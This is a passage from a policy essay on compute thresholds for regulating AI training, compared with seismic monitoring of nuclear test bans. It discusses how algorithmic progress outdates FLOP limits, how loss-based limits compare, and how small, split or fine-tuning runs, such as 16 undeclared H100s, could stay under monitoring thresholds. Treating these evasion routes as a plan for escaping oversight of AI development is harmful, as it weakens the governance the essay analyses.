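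| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 11.4 years |

To keep pace with a sixfold annual gain, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by 83 percent every year. By comparison, the seismic limit fell by roughly 10 percent a year, from 5 kt in 1958 to about 20 tons in 2012, and the 1958 and 2012 estimates refer to different kinds of monitoring.

The table probably overstates how quickly small runs will catch up. Davidson explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). In an invented example, a method improves efficiency fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP but by only 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI describes the analysis by Ho and colleagues as based on frontier models, so the rate may not apply to a network limited to 10²⁴ FLOP.

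Information from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, nevertheless suggests that existing thresholds are out of date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported on 4 December that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and California's SB 53 applies only above that level. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

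This also makes Rahman's claim that split training could match frontier models more plausible. The largest simulated network is equivalent to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site, and some of Anthropic's 2026 models may not have needed much more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. An evader would also need to know Anthropic's methods, which are largely secret. Unless it learned them through theft, leaks or independent discovery, it would get a weaker model from the same amount of computation.

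Regulators could measure capability instead of computation. OpenAI has proposed that companies set shared limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who thought this was much better than relying on computation alone, because so much progress comes from efficiency. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. For instance, it does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. A loss limit would not become outdated as quickly as one in FLOP, but it works only for models that developers let others measure, so it would not help a monitor find a hidden run.

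### What small efforts can achieve

A test ban can tolerate some undetected tests because, in the National Research Council's judgement, the tests that monitors are most likely to miss are also the least useful. The same is true of AI training at any given time, since larger runs generally produce better models. But the models that small runs can produce keep improving, while the amount a country can learn from a small nuclear test has changed little over the years.

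Small runs can also build on large ones. Anyone can download a powerful open model and continue its training for a new purpose, which takes far less computation than starting from nothing. MIRI's draft would therefore ban such further training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. At the speed the draft assumes, a single undeclared group of 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, without the owner having to split the run.
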